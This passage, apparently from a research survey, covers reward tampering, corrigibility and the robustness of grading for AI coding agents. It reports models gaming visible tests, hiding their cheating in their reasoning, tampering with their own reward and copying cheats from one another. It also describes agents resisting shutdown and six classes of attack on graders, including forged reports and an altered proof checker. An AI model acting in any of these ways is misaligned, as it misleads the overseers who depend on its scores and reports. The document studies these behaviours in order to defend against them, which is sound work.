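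These scores treat the mother's answer as correct, and the designers defined the counterfactual agent's goal the same way. The counterfactual agent therefore does better in the third case partly by definition, since nothing in the example makes the mother a better authority than the father. The first two cases are stronger evidence against the standard design. In the first, the standard agent takes a detour that doesn't help under either career, and in the second, it avoids the question even though both parents would give the same answer.

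### Leaving out one route to the reward

Sometimes the designer wants to protect something other than the reward function. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use *delicate state* to mean any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate interference, such as a user's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* counts the reward an action brings about, except reward that comes from changing the delicate state.

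In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into a river and take it.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 |
| Barge | Person falls in, 0 | 0 |

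An ordinary agent barges and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent treats this as the new starting point and takes the short way, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider reasonable in many cases. The agent will not push the person to clear the path, but the objective gives it no reason to prevent accidents.

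The agent evaluates each action $a$ against a default action $\bar a$. It works out how the rest of the world would develop after $a$, but fills in the delicate state with the values it would have had after $\bar a$. Several earlier designs are special cases that differ in which part of the state they protect and which values they fill in.

| Design | Delicate state | Value used for the reward |
|---|---|---|
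| Current-RF optimization | The reward function | Its present value |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | Its value had the safe policy acted |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces feedback | Its value after a separate draw from the agent's own policy |

These designs remove the agent's reason to change the delicate state on purpose, but none of them keeps the state from changing. They are enough only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in exactly the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

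A test of this approach used a simulated recommendation service where people become more interested in whatever they see. Treating user preferences as the delicate state slowed the drift in those preferences, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The drift continued because accurate recommendations kept showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Preferences in this simulation are not stable, so removing the incentive to manipulate them is not enough to protect them.

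### What the counterfactual requires

An agent can only estimate what would have happened under another policy, and to do so it needs a good causal model of its surroundings, including the people in them. Experiments alone cannot always provide one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally cannot measure path-specific effects lasting more than one step, because the state after the first step affects both the later work and the delicate state. The calculation needs the value that first-step state takes after $a$ for the work and the value it takes after $\bar a$ for the delicate state, and no real run has both. A designer can instead compute the effect in a simulator or add assumptions about how the two cases are related.

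This approach also takes a lot of computation. In the version Everitt and Hutter describe, the agent simulates the feedback people would have given under the default policy and retrains its reward predictor on that feedback, in principle at every step.

The default policy determines what the agent can learn. A policy that does nothing is unlikely to manipulate anyone, but it also gives people little to react to. Suppose an agent rewrites a date parser, and a user notices that the new version mishandles time zones and adds a test for them. If the default policy would have left the old parser alone, nobody would have noticed the problem or written the test. The counterfactual reward function therefore doesn't include the test, and the agent can ignore a valid correction. A more active default policy would prompt more feedback, and Everitt and Hutter suggest one that seeks out information or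 one that acts at random. But it would also have more influence on the people whose judgement it is supposed to leave alone.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. Even a simple instruction such as "ask a parent" requires them to define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

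Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses a counterfactual reward function but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent them. If the agent starts to ignore good corrections, people can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a different counterfactual to make agents accept corrections. An agent that expects a correction to stop it from earning rewards has a reason to prevent the correction. Penalising the agent for refusing corrections can lead it to stop people from requesting them, while rewarding it for accepting them can lead it to provoke requests.

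Hudson first gives the agent a free option to refuse any correction. The reward for each action is then the total the agent could have expected under its original goal if it had used this option, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for not using it. In a gridworld example, an agent on its way to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can first detour to a button that disables such requests. The values below are invented for illustration.

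| Plan | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | $10 + \delta$ |
| Press the button first, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, then accept | 9 | $9 + \delta$ |

The best plan is now to go directly and accept any shutdown. The detour loses a point and gains nothing, so the direct route ranks higher whatever the size of $\delta$. The agent is myopic over single actions and, as with approval before execution, receives the reward before it carries out the action, so the action cannot tamper with its own reward.

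In one test, Hudson's agents usually disabled an unauthorised shutdown tile and left the authorised one working, as intended. Agents trained in other ways almost never did this. In another test, agents given a large bonus for accepting corrections did nearly as well as Hudson's, but they often passed up good fruit to seek correction. Prompting language models with a goal like that of Hudson's agents also greatly reduced their attempts to escape a monitor.

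The method depends on accurate predictions of the value the agent would have obtained by refusing a correction. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking a correction when doing so has no downside for the agent, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the correction channel has at least a slight downside. The method does not prevent harm that the agent causes before anyone asks it to stop.

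### Pressing people for information

An agent that cannot influence its reward function may still gain from learning sooner what that function is. In the twin network, the actual reward function no longer determines the reward, but it is still evidence about the counterfactual one. The agent therefore has an incentive to make the actual reward function more informative.

Designers would often want this incentive, since it gives the agent a reason to ask questions. But the incentive applies to any way of getting an answer. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example could likewise badger a parent for an early answer, and the process would still be uninfluenceable. Designers have to rule out such methods separately, for instance by penalizing harm to people in the reward.

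### Fooling the sensors

Even a perfect reward function gives the wrong score if it receives false information. Everitt and colleagues call tampering with this information *RF-input tampering*, as opposed to tampering with the reward function itself. For example, a self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived. A counterfactual reward function does not help, because its information about the actual world still comes through the receiver.

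In another version of rocks and diamonds, the agent's view covers only four tiles near it, and the reward function uses only this view. The agent can add a fake diamond to the view by visiting a special tile, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

One reply is to use a *history-based reward*, which depends on the record of everything the agent has done and observed, not just the latest observation. The record includes the agent's visit to the special tile, so the reward function can discount the diamonds that appear afterwards. If some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a history-based reward function that encourages it must exist, because the function could reward only that sequence. In this gridworld, the sequence is to move up one step,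 move right one step, and then stop. Such a reward function would be useless in practice, since a designer who knew the right sequence could program it directly. A useful one would have to identify success however the agent achieved it, and still detect every way of corrupting the record.

The other reply is a *belief-based reward*, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. An agent that plans ahead has an internal model of the world, and a good model represents the picture on the lens as a picture. The reward function can therefore score what the agent believes about the diamonds instead of what the camera shows. This works only if the observations sometimes reveal where the diamonds are, because otherwise keeping track of them would not improve the model's predictions.

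The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as $(0.9, 0.1)$. After further training, it might represent the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$, and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite outcome. Everitt and colleagues again propose evaluating plans with the present model and ignoring future changes to it. This removes the agent's incentive to alter the model, but someone still has to work out what the numbers inside it mean.

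The 2026 experiments by Opryshko and colleagues show how important that model is. In one of their gridworlds, an agent waters tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Their filter prevented agents from exploiting the bucket only when the experimenters gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

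## What do hidden tests prevent, and how accurate are the scores they give?

Counterfactual rewards require a model of how the world would have developed without the agent. A developer grading a repaired date parser can more simply keep some of the tests out of the folder until the agent has stopped working. The grader then runs these *hidden tests* on the finished program and uses the results to determine the reward.

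In SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, a model receives the bug report and the code, but not the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the grader then runs two groups of tests on the model's change, or *patch*, one to check that it fixes the bug and the other to check that it hasn't broken anything else.

The agent can't return stored answers to tests it has never seen, keep adjusting its program until those tests pass, or edit a test file that isn't in its folder. But hiding the tests protects only their contents. The agent can still guess what they are likely to check, and its program still runs when the grader tests it.

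### What a gap between visible and hidden scores means

Developers often give the agent some visible tests to work with and keep others back. For example, the date parser's folder might contain 20 visible tests, none of them about the year 1900, which was not a leap year although it is divisible by four. The developer keeps back 20 more tests, three of which involve such years. Three invented programs would score as follows:

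| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stored answers for the visible dates | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repair that treats every fourth year as a leap year | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The visible tests can't distinguish these programs. The program with stored answers has a gap of 100 percentage points, which an honest repair would be very unlikely to produce. The program that gets 1900 wrong also has a gap, of 15 points, but an ordinary mistake causes it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore does not treat a gap as proof of cheating. Its monitor also checks the program for values copied from the visible tests.

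In seven of ten baseline training runs in *hacktrace* (2026), between 90% and 100% of the final solutions passed the visible tests, but only 1.7% passed all the tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between visible and hidden test scores on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. On one task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It instead produced a 2,900-line table of the visible tests' expected outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run chose the table because it selected by visible score, whereas selecting by hidden score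 would have kept the real compiler.

Most of the gaps had more ordinary causes. In one database program, each type of query worked separately, but the parts didn't share the information they needed to work together. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but they found few deliberate exploits when they classified the programs. The gap is better evidence of how much the visible score overstates a program's quality than of the agent's intent.

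Making more tests visible doesn't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25.

The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the work is sound either. Gabor and colleagues found three cases in which a model's shortcut passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed.

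### Tests that pass wrong work

A hidden test suite can pass wrong work (a *false pass*) or fail correct work (a *false failure*).

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example of a false pass from Django, a framework for building websites. The patch had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The hidden test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of password to text.

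Yu and colleagues looked for gaps in the tests throughout SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts had checked. They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a language model write patches that were wrong but still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

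*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an even higher figure. For each passing patch, an automated auditor tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the official patch would pass, and it succeeded for 26.8% of the patches. However, a patch can differ from the official one without being wrong, for example on an input that the task doesn't specify. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend recording such differences separately from the judgement that a patch is wrong. They also warn that additional tests can reject valid alternatives while catching missed faults.

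False passes are less common on contest problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes a check of 216 patches that had passed one benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution. The official judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site, rejected four (1.85%). The paper also cites a rate of 6.5% in another sample of 101. Contest organisers write tests to eliminate wrong solutions, whereas the developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests wanted to check one particular fix.

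### Tests that fail correct work

Tests written for one fix can reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

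In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't mention. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail before any tests ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

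The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, and then audited that too, this time for both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of tasks, the problem human reviewers chose most often was that the tests check too little. For AI reviewers, the figure was 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

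### What these errors do to training

Let $\mathrm{FP}$ be the probability that wrong work passes, and $\mathrm{FN}$ the probability that correct work fails. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, correct work receives $1-\mathrm{FN}$ on average and wrong work receives $\mathrm{FP}$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}.$$

Perfect tests have $J = 1$. If $J = 0$, correct and wrong work receive the same average reward, and if $J$ is negative, wrong work receives more.

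The 19.8% that Yu and colleagues report is the share of *passing* patches that are wrong, which differs from $\mathrm{FP}$, the share of *wrong* patches that pass. The top-ranked agent's scores give a rough estimate of $\mathrm{FP}$. If the stronger tests are always right, 37.8% of this agent's attempts were wrong, and 16.6% of all its attempts were wrong but had passed the original tests, so $\mathrm{FP}$ is $16.6/37.8$, or about 0.44. If the original tests also failed 10% of correct work, $J$ would be 0.46, so the difference in average reward between correct and wrong work would be less than half of what it would be with perfect tests.

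*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how $J$ affects a common training method for language models. The method samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Correct answers then score $J/\sigma$ higher than wrong ones on average.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, controlled by a single parameter as in the earlier worked example. The average change in the parameter is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the score difference. Changing the parameter changes $p$ by another factor of $p(1-p)$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, this gives

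$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Unless $p$ is already 0 or 1, every factor on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts without improving. In this model, reducing $J$ slows training but doesn't change where it ends, as long as $J$ stays positive. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at $J=0$ when they randomly corrupted the scores of a small model learning to write Python.

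Real training runs have limited time, so slower learning can also mean a worse result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final scores from these experiments. The score was 20.8 with accurate tests. With $J = 0.3$, it was 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes.

This analysis assumes that errors are random, but a hidden test suite makes the same errors every time. The Django tests would pass the same faulty password handling in every episode. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce an error. In one experiment they summarise, the checker for some arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this and solved 0.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained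 with an accurate checker.

Weak tests don't always have this effect. In another study in the survey, the tests for a set of short Python exercises let some wrong programs pass. This raised the training reward by 8.37 points but did not change accuracy on held-out tests, and the rate of false passes did not grow over 800 training steps. This may be because these errors differed from task to task, so the policy had no single trick to learn.

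False failures can follow a pattern too. If the tests require the name `get_annotation`, a model that never guesses that name gets no reward, even for a correct solution, and so learns nothing from the task. A model that remembers the original fix gets a reward, and training then strengthens its reliance on memory.

### How hidden tests leak

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so the solutions may have been in models' training data. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized this parameter from Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.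 Benchmark scores can therefore rise because models have memorized more, and memorization helps more when tests require unstated details.

Models can also copy solutions from a project's commit history, the log of past changes to its code. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had done this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

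Developers can prevent these leaks by writing new tests and keeping them private. But training on the scores creates another leak, because every reward reveals something about the tests. With 20 hidden tests, the number passed can take 21 values, so one score carries at most $\log_2 21$, or about 4.4, bits of information. A thousand episodes on the same task could reveal up to about 4,400 bits. The reset after each episode deletes the agent's folder but doesn't undo the changes that training made to the policy. Myopia doesn't prevent this leak, because the learning algorithm carries the information from one episode to the next whether or not the agent plans ahead.

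Choosing the best of many attempts can be enough to produce a misleading score. Suppose 1,000 programs each guess the answers to 100 hidden yes-or-no tests at random. They pass 50 tests on average, but the best will pass about 66. A developer who kept that program would see a gain of 16 points, although it would pass only about half of a new set of tests.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in data analysis. Researchers often set aside part of their data, called a *holdout*, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that when each new check depends on earlier results, researchers easily reach conclusions that fit only the holdout. It also gives a method, the *reusable holdout*, that allows many such checks with a guarantee against this.

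In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the amount of data the guarantee requires grows roughly with the square root of the number of checks, so 100 times as many checks require about ten times as much data. This is close to the best that any efficient method can do for arbitrary checks. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the reusable holdout leaks information whenever a researcher proposes a conclusion that fits the rest of the data but not the holdout. Hidden tests may likewise leak information when they give a low score to a program that passes only the visible tests, which is the case they are meant to catch.

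These results apply only loosely to programming tests, because they treat the holdout as a random sample, while developers choose tests by hand. The amount of information leaked also depends on how often training repeats a task. A few attempts at each of many thousands of tasks reveal little about any one task's tests, although the policy could still learn which habits the test writers share.

Developers can slow the leak of information about hidden tests by reporting only whether all the tests passed, which reveals at most one bit per episode, but the agent then gets no credit for partial progress. They can also replace the tests regularly, or keep a separate set that never affects the reward.

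### A leaky evaluator and a strict one

A separate check can also reveal cheating that doesn't depend on what the tests contain. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used two evaluators to study four open-weight language models training on difficult contest problems. The reward came mainly from a *leaky evaluator*, a standard testing program that runs the submitted code and loads other files the model supplies. A submission could therefore pass by interfering with the test run, the comparison of answers or the report of results.

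A *strict evaluator* checked the same submissions but never affected the reward. It ran each solution in a separate process and compared the answers itself, which blocked all three kinds of interference. Hiding the tests would not have prevented this interference, because none of the three kinds requires knowing the expected answers.

In one experiment, the models' instructions described the evaluator's weaknesses. Over 500 training steps, all four models' pass rates rose on the leaky evaluator but stayed near zero on the strict one. Telling the models not to exploit the weaknesses delayed and somewhat reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. In another experiment, the models had first trained on synthetic documents about how the testing environment worked, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. All four again learned to cheat. In their written reasoning, the two Qwen models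 hid or disguised about 30% of their confirmed cheating, and the Llama and Gemma models hid or disguised nearly all of theirs.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as confirmed cheating only if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. They checked 400 such submissions by hand and agreed with the label every time. False alarms were therefore rare, but this check doesn't measure how much cheating the rule missed. For example, the strict evaluator used the same test cases as the leaky one, so it passed some programs that simply contained the expected answers. Hidden tests would have caught many of these. A reliable audit needs new tests and a test run that the submitted program can't interfere with.

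The problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues describe an early study of automatic program repair in which the program being repaired was a PHP interpreter, and the test setup used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests.

### Cheating that training never rewarded

If hidden tests are accurate, cheating earns no reward, but a model can still learn to cheat from rewards for other behaviour. An early demonstration was Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers trained a model in a series of environments that each rewarded some form of dishonesty, starting with flattering users' political views and progressing to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then put the model in a situation they had never trained it in, with access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward.

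The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%) and hid the change in seven. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Training away the flattery greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The setup was artificial, since the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private space for its reasoning. Anthropic made no claim about how models of that time would behave in realistic conditions.

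Later work found that models can learn to cheat from very few examples. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, six models first trained on sample solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward did reinforce the cheating here, but the examples made it more likely to begin.

In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid showed that cheating can also spread without any training. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents had instructions not to tailor the program to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

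OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, compared with 33% in the first round in teams. Telling agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests appears to have caused the difference. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told this, while agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 when they were not.

When a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected" from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents got both a working method and apparent permission from the record, and that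 rejection removed only the permission.

The effect lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting with a new agent therefore removed most of the effect. The reset between episodes would do the same if it also cleared any shared record.

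Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

The agents saw labels but received no rewards, so the experiments can't show how quickly training with accurate hidden tests would make cheating rarer. They do show that a low score given afterward doesn't stop other agents from copying what they have already seen. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop cheating from spreading.

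## How can a grader be isolated from the agent's workspace?

Hidden tests keep the expected answers away from the agent while it works, but the grader usually has to run the agent's program to use them. An agent repairing a date parser stops when it hands in its work, but its code still runs during the tests. Depending on where the tests run, the code may be able to read the expected dates from memory, change the report of which tests passed, or alter a file that a later test opens.

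Some tasks avoid the problem because the grader doesn't have to run anything. If an agent has to find the best move in a chess position and write it in a file, the grader can compare that move with the right one. But to grade a repaired date parser, the grader has to run it.

### Six kinds of attack

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, sort the documented attacks on graders into six classes. In the date-parsing task, they would look like this:

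| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agent or its program gets hold of the expected dates |
| Forged results | The program makes the tests report passes that did not happen |
| Tampering with the checks | The agent alters the tests, or a tool that they depend on |
| Interference between tests | The program leaves something behind in one test that changes the result of another |
| Malicious output | The program returns data that crashes or misleads whatever reads it |
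| Misuse of access | The agent uses a website it is allowed to visit to find a published repair |

Weaknesses of these kinds are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing system that directs a coding agent to look for them. The system found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its attacks scored nearly full marks on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

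In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) examined 456 recorded agent runs from three benchmarks. Human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%). The 456 runs are a small selection from more than 31,000 and include some in which agents had been prompted to cheat, so 69% is not a general rate. Half of the first attempts to cheat came after the agent was 60% of the way through its run, usually after legitimate work, although the weaknesses that made cheating possible were there from the start.

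### Three places to decide the verdict

Developers usually give each agent a *container*, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. The main grading setups differ in what they put in the same container as the agent's code.

| Arrangement | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Where the expected answers are | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared container | Where the agent worked | Usually in the same container | Tests in that container |
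| Fresh container | In a clean environment | Usually in the same container | Tests in that container |
| Split verification | In a clean environment, renewed for each case | Outside | A trusted judge outside |

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, runs its tests in the same container the agent worked in. Anything the agent changed there, including tools the tests rely on, stays changed when the tests begin. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to pass the tests without doing the tasks, and didn't show them the grader's code. The models succeeded on 47 of the 89 tasks, and on 409 of 1,860 tasks across five related benchmarks. One task had three unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one would have left the other two open.

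### What a fresh container changes

A grader can copy the finished work into a new container and run the tests there. This leaves behind any tools the agent altered and any processes it left running. But the agent's code still runs alongside the tests in the new container, where it can change the verdict they report.

SWE-bench, the set of real bug reports, has this weakness. Its grader applies the agent's patch in a container and restores the official test files, but doesn't remove other files the patch added. Wang and colleagues showed that one short added file could change the reported result of every test. The tests were correct and the agent hadn't edited them, but the grader relied on a report that the agent's code had rewritten.

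Zeng and colleagues measured how much a fresh container helps on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attack and repair each grader for up to 15 rounds, a process they call *hardening*. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 passed the tests, per attempt:

| Type of attempt | Shared container | Fresh container | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
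| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints from published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Grading in a fresh container more than halved the success rate of attackers without hints, without harming honest work. Attackers with hints did worse than those without, probably because the hints described weaknesses that the fresh container had removed. But an attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded almost every time. Another attacker, GPT-5.6-Sol, had a higher success rate after grading moved to the fresh container, rising from 82.4% to 89.9%.

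One task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, illustrates why. The grader originally copied the agent's whole project folder into the fresh container, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. The hardening process changed the grader to copy only the one source file that needed fixing. The attacking model then interfered with a library that the tests used to compare numbers, and after another repair it fabricated answers, skipped tests or ended the test run early. Each repair led to a new attack because the agent's code still ran where the grader determined the result. In a separate test, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version but succeeded in all three against a version with only one round of repair.

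Hardening can also make tests reject correct work. When Zeng and colleagues skipped checking each repair against known good solutions and a new honest attempt, the pass rate for honest work fell to 71.2%.

Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from recorded runs, by working out which exploits would have been impossible if the grader had run in a separate environment. Separation would have blocked the exploit in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for each of four kinds of exposure: agents seeing protected information, controlling the grader's files, passing undeclared files into grading, and supplying the score themselves. It would have blocked none where the grader treated a crash as a pass, or where the tests were too weak to tell whether the agent had done the task.

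In one case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The grader rebuilt the project in isolation, but the submitted files included a setting that turned off the part of the checker that the verdict depended on, so the agent received full marks for a false proof.

### Following one task through SplitBench

*Split verification* keeps the expected answers and the verdict out of every container that the agent's code can reach. Houlamy and colleagues built a framework called SplitBench to do this. Their running example is a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. The agent has to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that a program can take every second or third character of a string. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, for instance, should give "ace". The grading proceeds as follows:

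1. The agent edits the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, in a container of its own. It can try out any expressions it likes, but these trials don't count towards the verdict.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares the project's files with the originals and collects the ones that have changed. It leaves out test files and compiled files, so any changes to the tests stay behind.
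3. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a clean version of the original environment and builds the interpreter.
4. For each *case*, which is one test or a group of tests that belong together, SplitBench starts a new container from that build. It sends in the expressions to evaluate, without the expected results.
5. A small program called an *adapter* runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the values that come out, without judging them.
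6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and is not too large.
7. A *trusted judge*, which runs outside the container and holds the expected answers, compares the values and decides whether the case passes.

SplitBench destroys each case's container when the case ends, so nothing left behind can affect another case. The agent's work passes only if it passes every case. In the original benchmark, a single file containing the expressions, the expected values and the instructions for comparing them runs alongside the agent's code. The converted task sends 109 inputs to the interpreter in four cases and keeps every expected value outside the containers.

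The trusted judge, which Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle, is an ordinary program. For the ABS task, it is 259 lines of code.

### Why a forged report fails

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the inputs, $e_1,\dots,e_n$ the expected values and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the values that come back. For exact comparisons, the judge passes the work only if

$$y_i = e_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The agent's code may take over the whole container, replace the adapter and return any values. But it cannot change the $e_i$ or the comparison, so a message that all tests passed has no effect on either. In the earlier model of corrupted feedback, the state the agent produces can affect its score only through the values $y_i$.

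The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to produce the right values without doing the work. A program is unlikely to guess a long string. But if ten tests each check only whether an operation succeeds or fails, random guessing gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. The task description may also reveal which operations should fail.

The judge also has to read data that hostile code may have written, so the data could be used to attack the judge. In one early conversion, the judge used a number from the agent's program to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the memory of the machine running the evaluation. A reviewer found the flaw, and SplitBench now limits the time and memory that any judge can use. If the judge crashes on the data it receives, the case fails. Crashes and timeouts inside the container also count as failures, which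 using separate containers does not ensure by itself.

The judge's code can be public. Only the expected answers, any unreleased inputs and the seed for any random inputs have to stay secret. An agent that knew the seed could calculate the random inputs in advance.

While Houlamy and colleagues were doing their study, Harbor, the framework that Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE use, added a less strict alternative. Its tool runs submitted code with few privileges inside the grading container, and file permissions keep that code from reading the expected answers. The tool is easier to fit into an existing grader, but the answers remain in the same container as the code, and each task's author has to decide whether to use the tool and which results to trust.

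### What it costs to convert existing tasks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. One AI agent rewrote the grading for each task, and another checked for mistakes until it approved the result. The median cost was about \$10 per task, and the agents' median working time was just under two hours. These figures exclude the coordinating agents, later revisions and the researchers' work on the instructions.

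The review found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions before approval, including at least one security problem in 67 conversions.

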